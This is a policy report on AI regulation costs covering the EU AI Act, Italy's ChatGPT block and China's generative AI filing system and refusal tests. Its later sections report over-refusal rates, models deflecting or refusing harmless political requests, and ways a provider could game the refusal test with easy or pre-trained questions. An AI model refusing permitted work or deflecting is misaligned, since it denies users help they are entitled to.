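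The study's team replied that September in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems, and had ignored what companies already did. Their own projection assumed that 10% of systems were high-risk. Over the same five years, it comes to €2.4 billion with fast growth and €1.0 billion with slow growth. Certification by outside examiners, which the reply left out, would raise the higher figure to €4.4 billion, a seventh of Mueller's estimate.

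Mueller's total does not fit his own account of the law either. In his press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he said the Act would class more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors as high-risk. A third of €31 billion is about €10 billion. CEPS considered even that share far too large because the proposal listed particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not timetabling programs.

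The predicted fall in investment has even less support. The 17% is an increase in the cost of a system, and predicting a fall in investment from it requires estimating how many projects companies would cancel at the higher cost. Renda and colleagues did not estimate this, though some of the companies they interviewed said they might avoid regulated products altogether.

Mueller had the stronger argument about small firms. He wrote that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS objected that he had probably added the top set-up cost of €330,000 to the yearly cost of €71,400. But the original study had done the same addition, and gave a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company of 100 people with no quality management system. Commission staff called it "misleading" to count the cost of such systems because most AI companies already had them, according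 to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). But the original study had found that small firms were less likely to have one. Mueller also cited quality management to defend his overall figure of €31 billion, though that figure can be reproduced without it.

He was right that the dispute depended on how many systems the law would treat as high-risk, which nobody could know until legislators had settled the list. Other readers made the same mistake of applying a figure for one system to the whole market. DataGuidance's headline about the study put the cost of compliance at 17% of all AI investment. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, was still using the larger number after the rebuttal, in a March 2026 article called *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. By then the five years had passed without the high-risk duties taking effect, and the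 EU was preparing to postpone them.

### General-purpose models and the dispute of November 2023

The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their purpose, which made it hard to apply to a model with no particular purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies soon began building the model behind it into many kinds of products. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the bill with separate duties for foundation models, a common term at the time for large models that others build products on.

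By the autumn, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states were moving towards a tiered scheme with stricter duties for more powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then turned against it. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's account of the talks, attributed the reversal to pressure from the three countries' AI companies. The most prominent were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both trying to compete with much larger American developers.

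According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the three governments opposed statutory duties for foundation models in a joint paper, regarding them as "untested norms". They argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*.

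France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct instead of statutory duties. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. The code would be open to large and small companies and would bind those that signed it, but The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that it would carry no penalties at first.

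The economic argument was that much of the work of documenting and testing a model costs about the same whatever the developer's size. If the work costs €1 million, it adds 10% to a €10 million project and 1% to a €100 million one, so a uniform duty would most burden the companies that the three governments wanted to help. This supports lighter duties for small developers but is a poor argument for exempting the largest ones, most of which were American.

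Supporters of binding duties answered that a code without outside checks or penalties would change little. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure. Supporters also argued that exempting model developers would shift more of the compliance cost to companies that build on their models and are less able to do the work. For example, a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model can test its own product, but it cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain the model to remove a dangerous ability.

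They also disputed the size of the burden. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the duties the Parliament proposed as a percentage of the total investment needed to build a general-purpose model. That is a better measure than a sum in euros when training a leading model costs tens of millions. The three governments argued from principle and industrial policy and did not estimate the cost to European developers.

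They got part of what they wanted. The Commission offered a compromise that, in Taylor Wessing's assessment, kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. In December 2023, the negotiators reached a deal that set binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied, and the Commission could not fine them until a year after the duties took effect.

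### What the final Act conceded to cost

The Act entered into force in August 2024. The 2021 proposal had already limited costs, mainly by imposing no new duties for most AI systems beyond, in some cases, telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Legislators then narrowed the high-risk group by exempting listed systems that, for example, perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. This change reduces the number of systems that must comply but not the cost of compliance for each one.

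The Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

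A common rule of thumb for the computing used in training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about one-thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross it after about 17 trillion tokens.

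The threshold addresses much of the objection about scale. A developer can calculate how many operations training will take before it begins, without paying for an evaluation, and a company that can afford 10²⁵ operations can usually afford to test the model. But computing is only a proxy for danger. Better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss some capable models. It will also cover more developers as budgets grow.

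The Act's exemptions for research and open-source work are limited. The Act does not apply to AI developed solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a product goes on the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation duties, but must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. It loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Developers of open-source systems for high-risk uses have the same duties as developers of other high-risk systems.

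Regulatory sandboxes address delay and uncertainty. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision before launch. The Act required every member state to set up at least one, with priority and normally free access for small firms. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for breaking its rules. A sandbox can help a company find out sooner what the law requires, but the company still has to do the work of complying.

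Small firms also get a simpler documentation form, lower assessment fees and lower maximum fines. Companies with fewer than ten employees can use a simplified quality management system. A company of 50 gets less relief, since the Act provides only that its procedures should be proportionate to its size. Renda and colleagues had estimated that such a company would face first-year costs of €216,000 to €319,000 if it had no quality management system.

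These concessions correspond to the costs the Commission had counted, mainly paperwork and staff time, and to the complaints of small firms and European model developers. They did not satisfy the larger technology companies. In June 2024 their trade association, CCIA, published a legal analysis by Martin Ebers. CCIA's *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) summarised the analysis as a warning of overregulation and unjustified compliance costs.

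### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, creating a rare chance to observe what users lose when a government restricts an AI product. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns.

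In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky tested whether the block affected programmers. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other two countries from the change in Italy over the same days. The result is the effect of the block, provided that nothing else affected Italy alone.

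Their main measure was whether a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download. On a typical day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published one. In the first two working days of the block, that share fell by about 1.0 percentage point in Italy and rose by 0.2 points in the other countries. The difference of 1.2 points is half the usual rate, so the paper reported that output fell by around 50%. The effect disappeared over the next three working days. There was no significant change in broader measures of activity, even at the start, or among users who listed no organisation. Searches for tools to get round the block rose sharply, and the economists suggested that programmers had lost time setting them up.

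A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaced the paper and no longer reported the 50% fall. The new version covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the block. The average Italian user's output did not change significantly in quantity or quality, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4% in the chance that a user produced something on a given day. Users did close about a third fewer issues (bug reports and other tasks). Programmers with newer accounts became roughly 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them code with errors they could not recognise.

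A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a loss. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it, and estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In its data, inexperienced programmers gained the most output from having ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. Bonabi and colleagues argued that a few days are too short to judge work that moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. This makes their longer window more convincing, but it also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect only one of the countries.

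Even the 6.4% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a safety rule. The block was easy to evade, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so the figure may understate the effect of losing all AI tools in 2023. But it overstates the effect of most safety requirements, because the block took away a whole product overnight, one that Italian programmers were already using. A filter or a refusal rule leaves programmers with nearly all of what they had, and a rule that delays a new model leaves them with the old one.

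## China's filing system and refusal test, 2023 to 2025

On 11 April 2023, less than two weeks after Italy blocked ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI and gave the public a month to comment. OpenAI did not accept users from China, and Chinese companies were hurrying to launch their own chatbots. The final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, came out in July and took effect on 15 August. In them, the CAC dropped or softened most of the duties that would have burdened developers heavily, but left the political duties almost unchanged.

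### What changed between April and July

The table compares the clauses that affected cost. It uses two English translations: *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, and *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

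| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only; research and internal use are exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
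| Unacceptable answers | Filter them, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar methods | Stop and remove them promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
| Safety assessment | All providers, before launch | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people; no mention of timing |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fine |
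| Development | One article in support of innovation | Equal emphasis on development and security, and support for shared computing and public training data |

The exemption for research and internal use frees many organisations from the whole procedure, including banks that give their staff a chatbot and laboratories that train models without releasing them. How much the CAC conceded with this exemption depends on how the earlier draft is translated. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers research and development as well as public services. Sun and Zeng (2023) argued in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that this misreads the Chinese, and that the draft covered research and development only when it led to a public service. Even on their reading, the exemption gave companies some certainty, because the draft did not define "the public" and a supplier could not tell whether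 a chatbot licensed to a single company counted as a public service.

No developer could have met the draft's accuracy clauses, because language models sometimes state falsehoods and much of their training data comes from the open internet, where nobody can verify every page. Read literally, the draft came close to a ban. The final text requires developers to work toward accuracy rather than guarantee it. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, interpret this change as the CAC's recognition that the original duty was technically impossible to meet.

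According to The China Project's July 2023 analysis, *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, the three-month deadline would have added expense by making providers fine-tune models outside their normal development cycle, including old models still in use. The burden would have been heaviest for open-source developers, who might have released fewer models as a result. Under the final rules, a provider can retrain the model or correct the problem in other ways.

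Other changes mattered less, and a few added work for providers. The final rules dropped the draft's fine, but its maximum was only about $14,000, and penalties in other laws still apply. Providers now have to report illegal content to the authorities. Sun and Zeng also interpret the rules as letting inspectors require the training data and algorithms themselves, while the draft required only descriptions. The final rules kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values" and the list of forbidden content, which includes false information and incitement to subversion.

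### Who asked for the changes

During the consultation, industry representatives and lawyers questioned whether anyone could guarantee the authenticity of training data, since much of it comes from the open internet or from other models. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the safety assessment to services that could influence public opinion, and the final text does so. Sun and Zeng, who reported both objections, added that a small business building on an open-source model often cannot find out what data went into it, and so could not have made the disclosures the draft required or carried out the assessment properly.

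The companies that gave feedback included Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and the image recognition specialists YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk. Research institutes linked to the industry ministry also took part. Sun and Zeng inferred that this feedback had shaped the final text because the revisions matched the objections. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, also attribute the narrower scope and lighter duties to the consultation.

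Other ministries probably influenced the final rules too. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies co-signed the final version, including the state planning commission and the ministries of science and industry, which are responsible for promoting technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described a similar change in an earlier CAC rule on recommendation algorithms. The market regulator joined as a co-signatory, and the final version added a clause against monopolistic uses of algorithms. Similar bargaining would explain why the articles on development appeared only after the economic ministries had joined.

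Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, noted that the rules came out a day after Premier Li Qiang met technology companies and offered them public support. The meeting cannot have caused the revisions, because the CAC had approved the final text internally on 23 May, seven weeks earlier. But the meeting and the revisions both fit the government's effort to restore investors' confidence when the economy was weak, after a long crackdown on technology companies.

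The main argument for leniency was about national strength. According to Zou and Zhang, Wang Liming, a prominent law professor, wrote that China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically. American companies were making the same argument about falling behind China. Nobody involved seems to have put a figure on any of these costs, whereas the European Commission had paid consultants to count hours of work. Chinese companies and scholars instead argued that particular duties were impossible or pointless, and the text changed on those points. The duties on political content may also have been expensive, but the consultation did little to weaken them.

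### How a provider files

The Chinese word for filing, *beian*, usually means placing something on record, but for generative AI the procedure works more like a licence. The Interim Measures do not explicitly require providers to file before launch. Jia and Wang took this as a possible relaxation, but companies soon acted as if filing first were required. By 4 September 2023, within three weeks of the rules taking effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to launch publicly.

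A provider must first decide whether it has to file under Article 17, which covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older internet rules, and the Interim Measures do not define it. A chatbot that anyone can ask about politics is very likely to qualify. Under the rules, a company that sells access to its model through a programming interface is also a provider, so a developer cannot avoid filing by letting someone else run the public-facing app.

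The next step is the safety assessment. In February 2024, Technical Committee 260 (TC260), China's standards body for cybersecurity, published a technical document on how to carry one out. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For each requirement on training data, the model and the service, the assessor records whether the provider conforms and attaches evidence. If the provider does its own assessment, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person in charge of legal matters all sign the report.

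Failing a requirement does not automatically end the application. The provider can show that a different measure has the same effect, or describe what it has done so far and how it plans to comply. The report's conclusion is then that the provider meets the requirements in part. TC260 set no limit on the number of unmet requirements, which leaves the regulator considerable discretion.

The provider submits the report to the CAC's office in its own province. That office reviews the application and forwards it to the central CAC, which makes the final decision. The provider also needs an entry in the algorithm registry, which the CAC created under its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. According to Zou and Zhang, this entry covers the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and the provider's own assessment of it.

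After approval, the provider must publish its filing number and update its registry entry within ten days of a change. It must repeat the safety assessment internally after an important update to the model, and keep enough monitoring staff for the size of the service.

The 2024 document also requires companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use one that its developer has already filed, which in practice ruled out leading American models for public services. A company that connects its app to a filed model can usually register with the provincial office, which is a lighter procedure than a full filing. This saves compliance costs but limits the company to the capabilities of the models on the approved list.

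### The 31 risks

TC260 based a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on the 2024 document. The government issued the standard in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it. The 2024 document and the standard list the same 31 risks and require providers to write banks of test questions about them.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
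|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harm to the national image | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
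| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in, for example, medical services | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the bank must contain at least 2,000, so the provider chooses the subjects of the rest. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and has people check the model's answers, then repeats the test with software checking them. Both times, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a model that fails one in ten of them may do far better with ordinary users.

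Both texts define the model's content as its direct output, before any further processing. A provider that relies on a filter to block bad answers therefore cannot count the blocked answers towards the 90%. It has to train the model itself to answer acceptably, which risks a safety tax.

The rules can also reduce capability by shrinking the training data. A provider must sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the whole source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks. If 6,000 of a website's 100,000 pages fail, the provider also loses the 94,000 acceptable pages. The provider must then filter the data it collects. After filtering, at least 96% of a 4,000-item sample checked by hand must be acceptable, and at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software. The 2024 document also banned training on any information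 that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard omits that ban and the requirement that companies build only on filed models.

The checking itself takes fairly little work. For a text-only model in one language, people have to read 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and, under the 2025 standard, another 600 answers in the refusal test. At an assumed two minutes each, that takes one person about 187 hours, or five weeks. Writing the questions and maintaining a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords would take longer. The provider should update the keywords every week and the questions every month, so some of the compliance work continues for as long as the service runs.

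Few of the 31 risks resemble the dangers that concern American and British testers. The 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of these. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

### The refusal test

A model that refused every question would score 100% on the check of its answers, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks. TC260 therefore added a second test with two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first bank contains questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups. It might include a request for a leaflet urging a province to secede. The second contains questions the model should answer, such as how the National People's Congress passes a law. These cover 13 subjects: China's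 political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

The provider draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. With 300 questions in each set, it can wrongly answer up to 15 and wrongly refuse up to 15.

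The result depends partly on which questions come up. Let *p* be the model's true over-refusal rate, the share of all such harmless questions that it would refuse. If each question is an independent draw, the chance of no more than 15 refusals in 300 is

P(pass) = Σ C(300, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 15,

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 300.

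| True over-refusal rate | Expected refusals in 300 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 | 98% |
| 5% | 15 | 57% |
| 7% | 21 | 10% |

A model with a true rate exactly at the 5% limit fails more than 40% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a developer needs a true rate of roughly 3.3%, so a cautious company faces a stricter limit than the written one. The test also passes one in ten models with a true rate of 7%. With 1,000 questions and the same limit, such a model would pass less than 1% of the time.

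The same arithmetic applies to the questions that the model should refuse. If errors on the two sets are independent, a model with a 3% error rate on each passes both checks 96% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate on each passes both only 32% of the time. Making a model stricter on all questions does not help much. A model that wrongly answers 7% of the forbidden questions and wrongly refuses 3% of the harmless ones has about a 10% chance of passing both checks, and that chance stays the same if stricter training reverses the two rates. The developer has to make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart, which takes better data and more work than adding refusals.

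China's rules therefore limit one kind of capability loss while creating another. The EU's AI Act has no similar limit on refusals. Some of the models that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned for safety would probably fail the Chinese check, although its questions don't have to be as tricky as the XSTest prompts those models refused.

Nobody involved appears to have published the reason for the cap, but two explanations are plausible. One is that developers influenced it. Baidu and Alibaba's cloud division helped draft both documents, DeepSeek joined for the 2025 standard, and all of them would lose customers if their chatbots refused too much. The other is that the government wanted chatbots to answer. Most of the subjects concern China's institutions, culture and past, and officials would rather a chatbot give an approved account of these than say nothing.

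The thresholds did not change in 2025, but they carried less legal weight. In 2024 they were among the requirements for the assessment. The 2025 standard lists them in an appendix of reference methods, and its GB/T designation means that it is recommended, not mandatory. The main text still requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, with no allowance for error. CSET doubted that the government could enforce the standard's stricter provisions, given the intense competition and rapid release of new models in China.

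### What a model can lose and still pass

The second check counts refusals, but neither text defines a refusal. If a user asks what caused the famine of 1959 to 1961 and the model replies with two sentences about the importance of agriculture, an assessor could well record that as an answer. A model can also repeat the official position without addressing the question. This is safer for the provider than a frank answer, which might count as harming the national image. The list of risks includes content that fails to help the user only for specialised services, such as medical advice.

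Accuracy has no pass mark either. Providers must use technical measures to make answers more accurate and useful, but under the standard the assessor checks only that the technical documents describe these measures. TC260 also defined accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception", which is a poor guide on subjects where the government controls what most people read.

The assessment does not measure reasoning. A Chinese model could lose as much accuracy as s1.1-32B did after training on DirectRefusal and still pass if it refused the right questions. Competition may prevent such a loss, since customers notice when a chatbot makes arithmetic mistakes.

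A provider can also dilute the bank of questions to answer with easy ones. The bank needs at least 20 questions on each of the 13 subjects, or 260 in all, and the provider can choose the rest freely. In a bank of 1,000, the other 740 could be questions that no model would refuse. The model could then refuse 50 of the 260, almost one in five, and its overall refusal rate would still be 5%. The bank also does not have to include chemistry, biology or computer security, where harmless questions most resemble dangerous ones and Western models often refuse too much.

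In one case, the rule requires a model to refuse harmless questions. The developer of a specialised model may leave irrelevant subjects out of the bank of questions to answer, but then has to add them to the bank of questions to refuse. If the developer of a car repair chatbot left out Chinese history, the chatbot would have to refuse a question about the Ming dynasty. The developer avoids testing answers on subjects outside the model's field, but users who ask about those subjects don't get an answer.

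Providers also write their own test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, so a provider may have trained its model on questions very similar to those in the assessment. The calculation above assumes that the questions represent what users ask. If the model has been trained on them, it may pass even though its true over-refusal rate is well above 5%. The regulator would need to write new questions to detect this.

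## What China's rules have cost Chinese developers

The CAC also tests models itself, so a provider that trains its model on its own test questions still has to satisfy officials. According to the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a provider supplies two kinds of test account, one with its extra filters on and one without, so that officials can question the model directly. If the provincial office is dissatisfied after its tests, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. A company that fails the central CAC's review has to start the filing again.

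### A registration or a licence

Researchers disagree about whether this procedure is a registration or a licence. The answer affects the burden on developers, because registration takes up staff time, whereas a licence can delay a launch until the regulator is satisfied.

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, took the first view, citing lawyers who had observed that many AI companies only had to register their safety assessments with the CAC's local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that regulators had made registration work more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

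Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the regulatory process. The lawyers described two parallel procedures. The older one, entry in the algorithm registry, is largely a formality, and the 2022 rules behind it let a company register up to ten working days after launch. The newer one applies to generative AI for the public, and officials test the model before launch. A company may have to fine-tune its model several times before the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts it.

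Companies' experience mostly supports Sheehan. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an employee of a Hangzhou AI company who told the Financial Times in 2024 that a special CAC team came to its office to carry out the audit. The company failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its peers what to change, and passed the second time. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed under this procedure, particularly those with many users or illegal content.

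A leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023 for lacking the required licences, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023). This also supports the licence view, but less than it seems to, because the store acted two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect and cited, in its notice, earlier rules on synthetic media and licences from the industry ministry.

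Zhang's description fits companies that build on someone else's filed model and so need only the lighter registration. The Guangzhou guide does not require a safety assessment report from these companies, but they still have to supply blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts, so even this route involves some examination. For a company with its own public chatbot, filing is effectively a licence.

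The boundary between full filing and registration may also influence how companies build products. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a consultancy's guide, advises that a company needs a full filing if it fine-tunes a model's weights or runs an open-source model itself. If it only writes prompts for a filed model, registration may be enough. A small firm could save months by leaving the model as it is, even where fine-tuning would produce a better product.

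### How long companies wait

The CAC publishes the number of successful filings but not waiting times or rejections. The fastest known cases were the first. Eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the public in late August 2023, according to Asian Legal Business, about two weeks after the rules took effect. The Hangzhou company said its filing took months.

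Consultants' estimates also run to months. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* estimates that the simpler algorithm registration takes up to 40 working days. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that talks with the regulator add one to three months before a company formally submits a generative AI filing. Both firms sell help with the process, so they have a reason to make it look difficult.

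In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, about 45% of which had completed a filing, as Bit Wise noted. Research institutions had developed 60 of them and may never have wanted to offer those to the public. Even if none of the 60 had filed, only about 56% of the rest would have. Some of the other models without a completed filing were probably waiting for one, but nobody outside the CAC knows how many. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. A company could therefore remain in the process for a long time without being counted as rejected.

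The table shows how filings have grown. Its figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), as reported in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). For 2023, the monthly averages start from 15 August, when the rules took effect.

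| End of | Services filed, total | New filings per month since previous row | Products registered locally, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | 14 | not reported |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 | 955 |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took the rise from 64 filings in 2023 to 238 in 2024 as a sign that the CAC had grown confident in its ability to control what models say. But most of that rise comes from comparing four and a half months of 2023 with all of 2024, and the monthly rate rose by only about 40%. Filings did accelerate later. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 120 new filings for May and June 2026, as many as in the first four months of the year.

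More approvals do not necessarily mean shorter waits. Fifty approvals a month could come from a queue of 50 services that each wait one month, or a queue of 300 that each wait six. Registrations are better evidence that the burden has eased, because each one is a product that reached the public without a full filing. Local offices approved 520 of them in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 497 full filings.

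Apple has had one of the longest known waits. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, received regulatory approval in China in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). By mid-October, nearly two years after its launch elsewhere, it had still not reached users in mainland China (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). Apple also needed Chinese partners, reportedly Baidu and Alibaba, so some of the delay may have been due to business negotiations. Foreign companies can also expect closer scrutiny, since Yin and colleagues report that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on software or infrastructure abroad.

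Chinese developers lose less from the wait because their domestic rivals have to file too, and leading American chatbots are largely absent from the market. But new companies are at a disadvantage because competitors that have already filed can keep selling while the newcomers wait. Bit Wise suggested that some developers might launch abroad first or concentrate on business customers, where the hurdles are lower.

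### Political refusals and altered answers

Researchers have measured what Chinese models refuse much more thoroughly than how long their developers wait. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested ten models with requests about political activity. They changed only the setting of each request, from China to a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The table gives the percentage of requests that four Chinese models explicitly refused.

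| Model | Set in China | Set in a foreign country |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 84.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8 | 12.5 |

DeepSeek was eight times as likely to refuse a request set in China as one set abroad. Doubao also refused most of the requests set abroad, so some of its refusals reflect general caution about political activity. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise, even when the aim was peaceful support for the government. They may therefore refuse to help a citizen plan a patriotic rally.

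In Chinese, the models refused less often and deflected more. A deflection could easily count as an answer under China's refusal test. Liu and colleagues cautioned that the average gap between Chinese and American models depended on which models they included, and that their experiments could not show whether regulation had caused the refusals.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would assist with information operations. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, although the claims appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models.

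Some Chinese developers restrict their models more than others. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, also tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on its 10,030 prompts. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, most of them about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8 Max refused far more often in the 2026 experiment, but the two studies used different prompts, so this doesn't show that Alibaba became stricter.

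Refusal counts can also be misleading. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about those from other regions. But some of the apparent refusals across the models it tested were responses stating that the model had no information about the person.

Other studies looked at the content of the answers. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and the answers they gave were shorter and less accurate. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a ten-question test on Taiwan's sovereignty. MiniMax M2 scored five out of ten in Chinese and six in English, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both.

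R1 did worse on the ten-question Taiwan test than DeepSeek's earlier chat model, which had scored five in Chinese. R1's written reasoning included the official position that Taiwan has always been part of China. Stronger reasoning therefore did not prevent political restrictions from affecting the model's answers on this subject, though ten questions are a very small sample.

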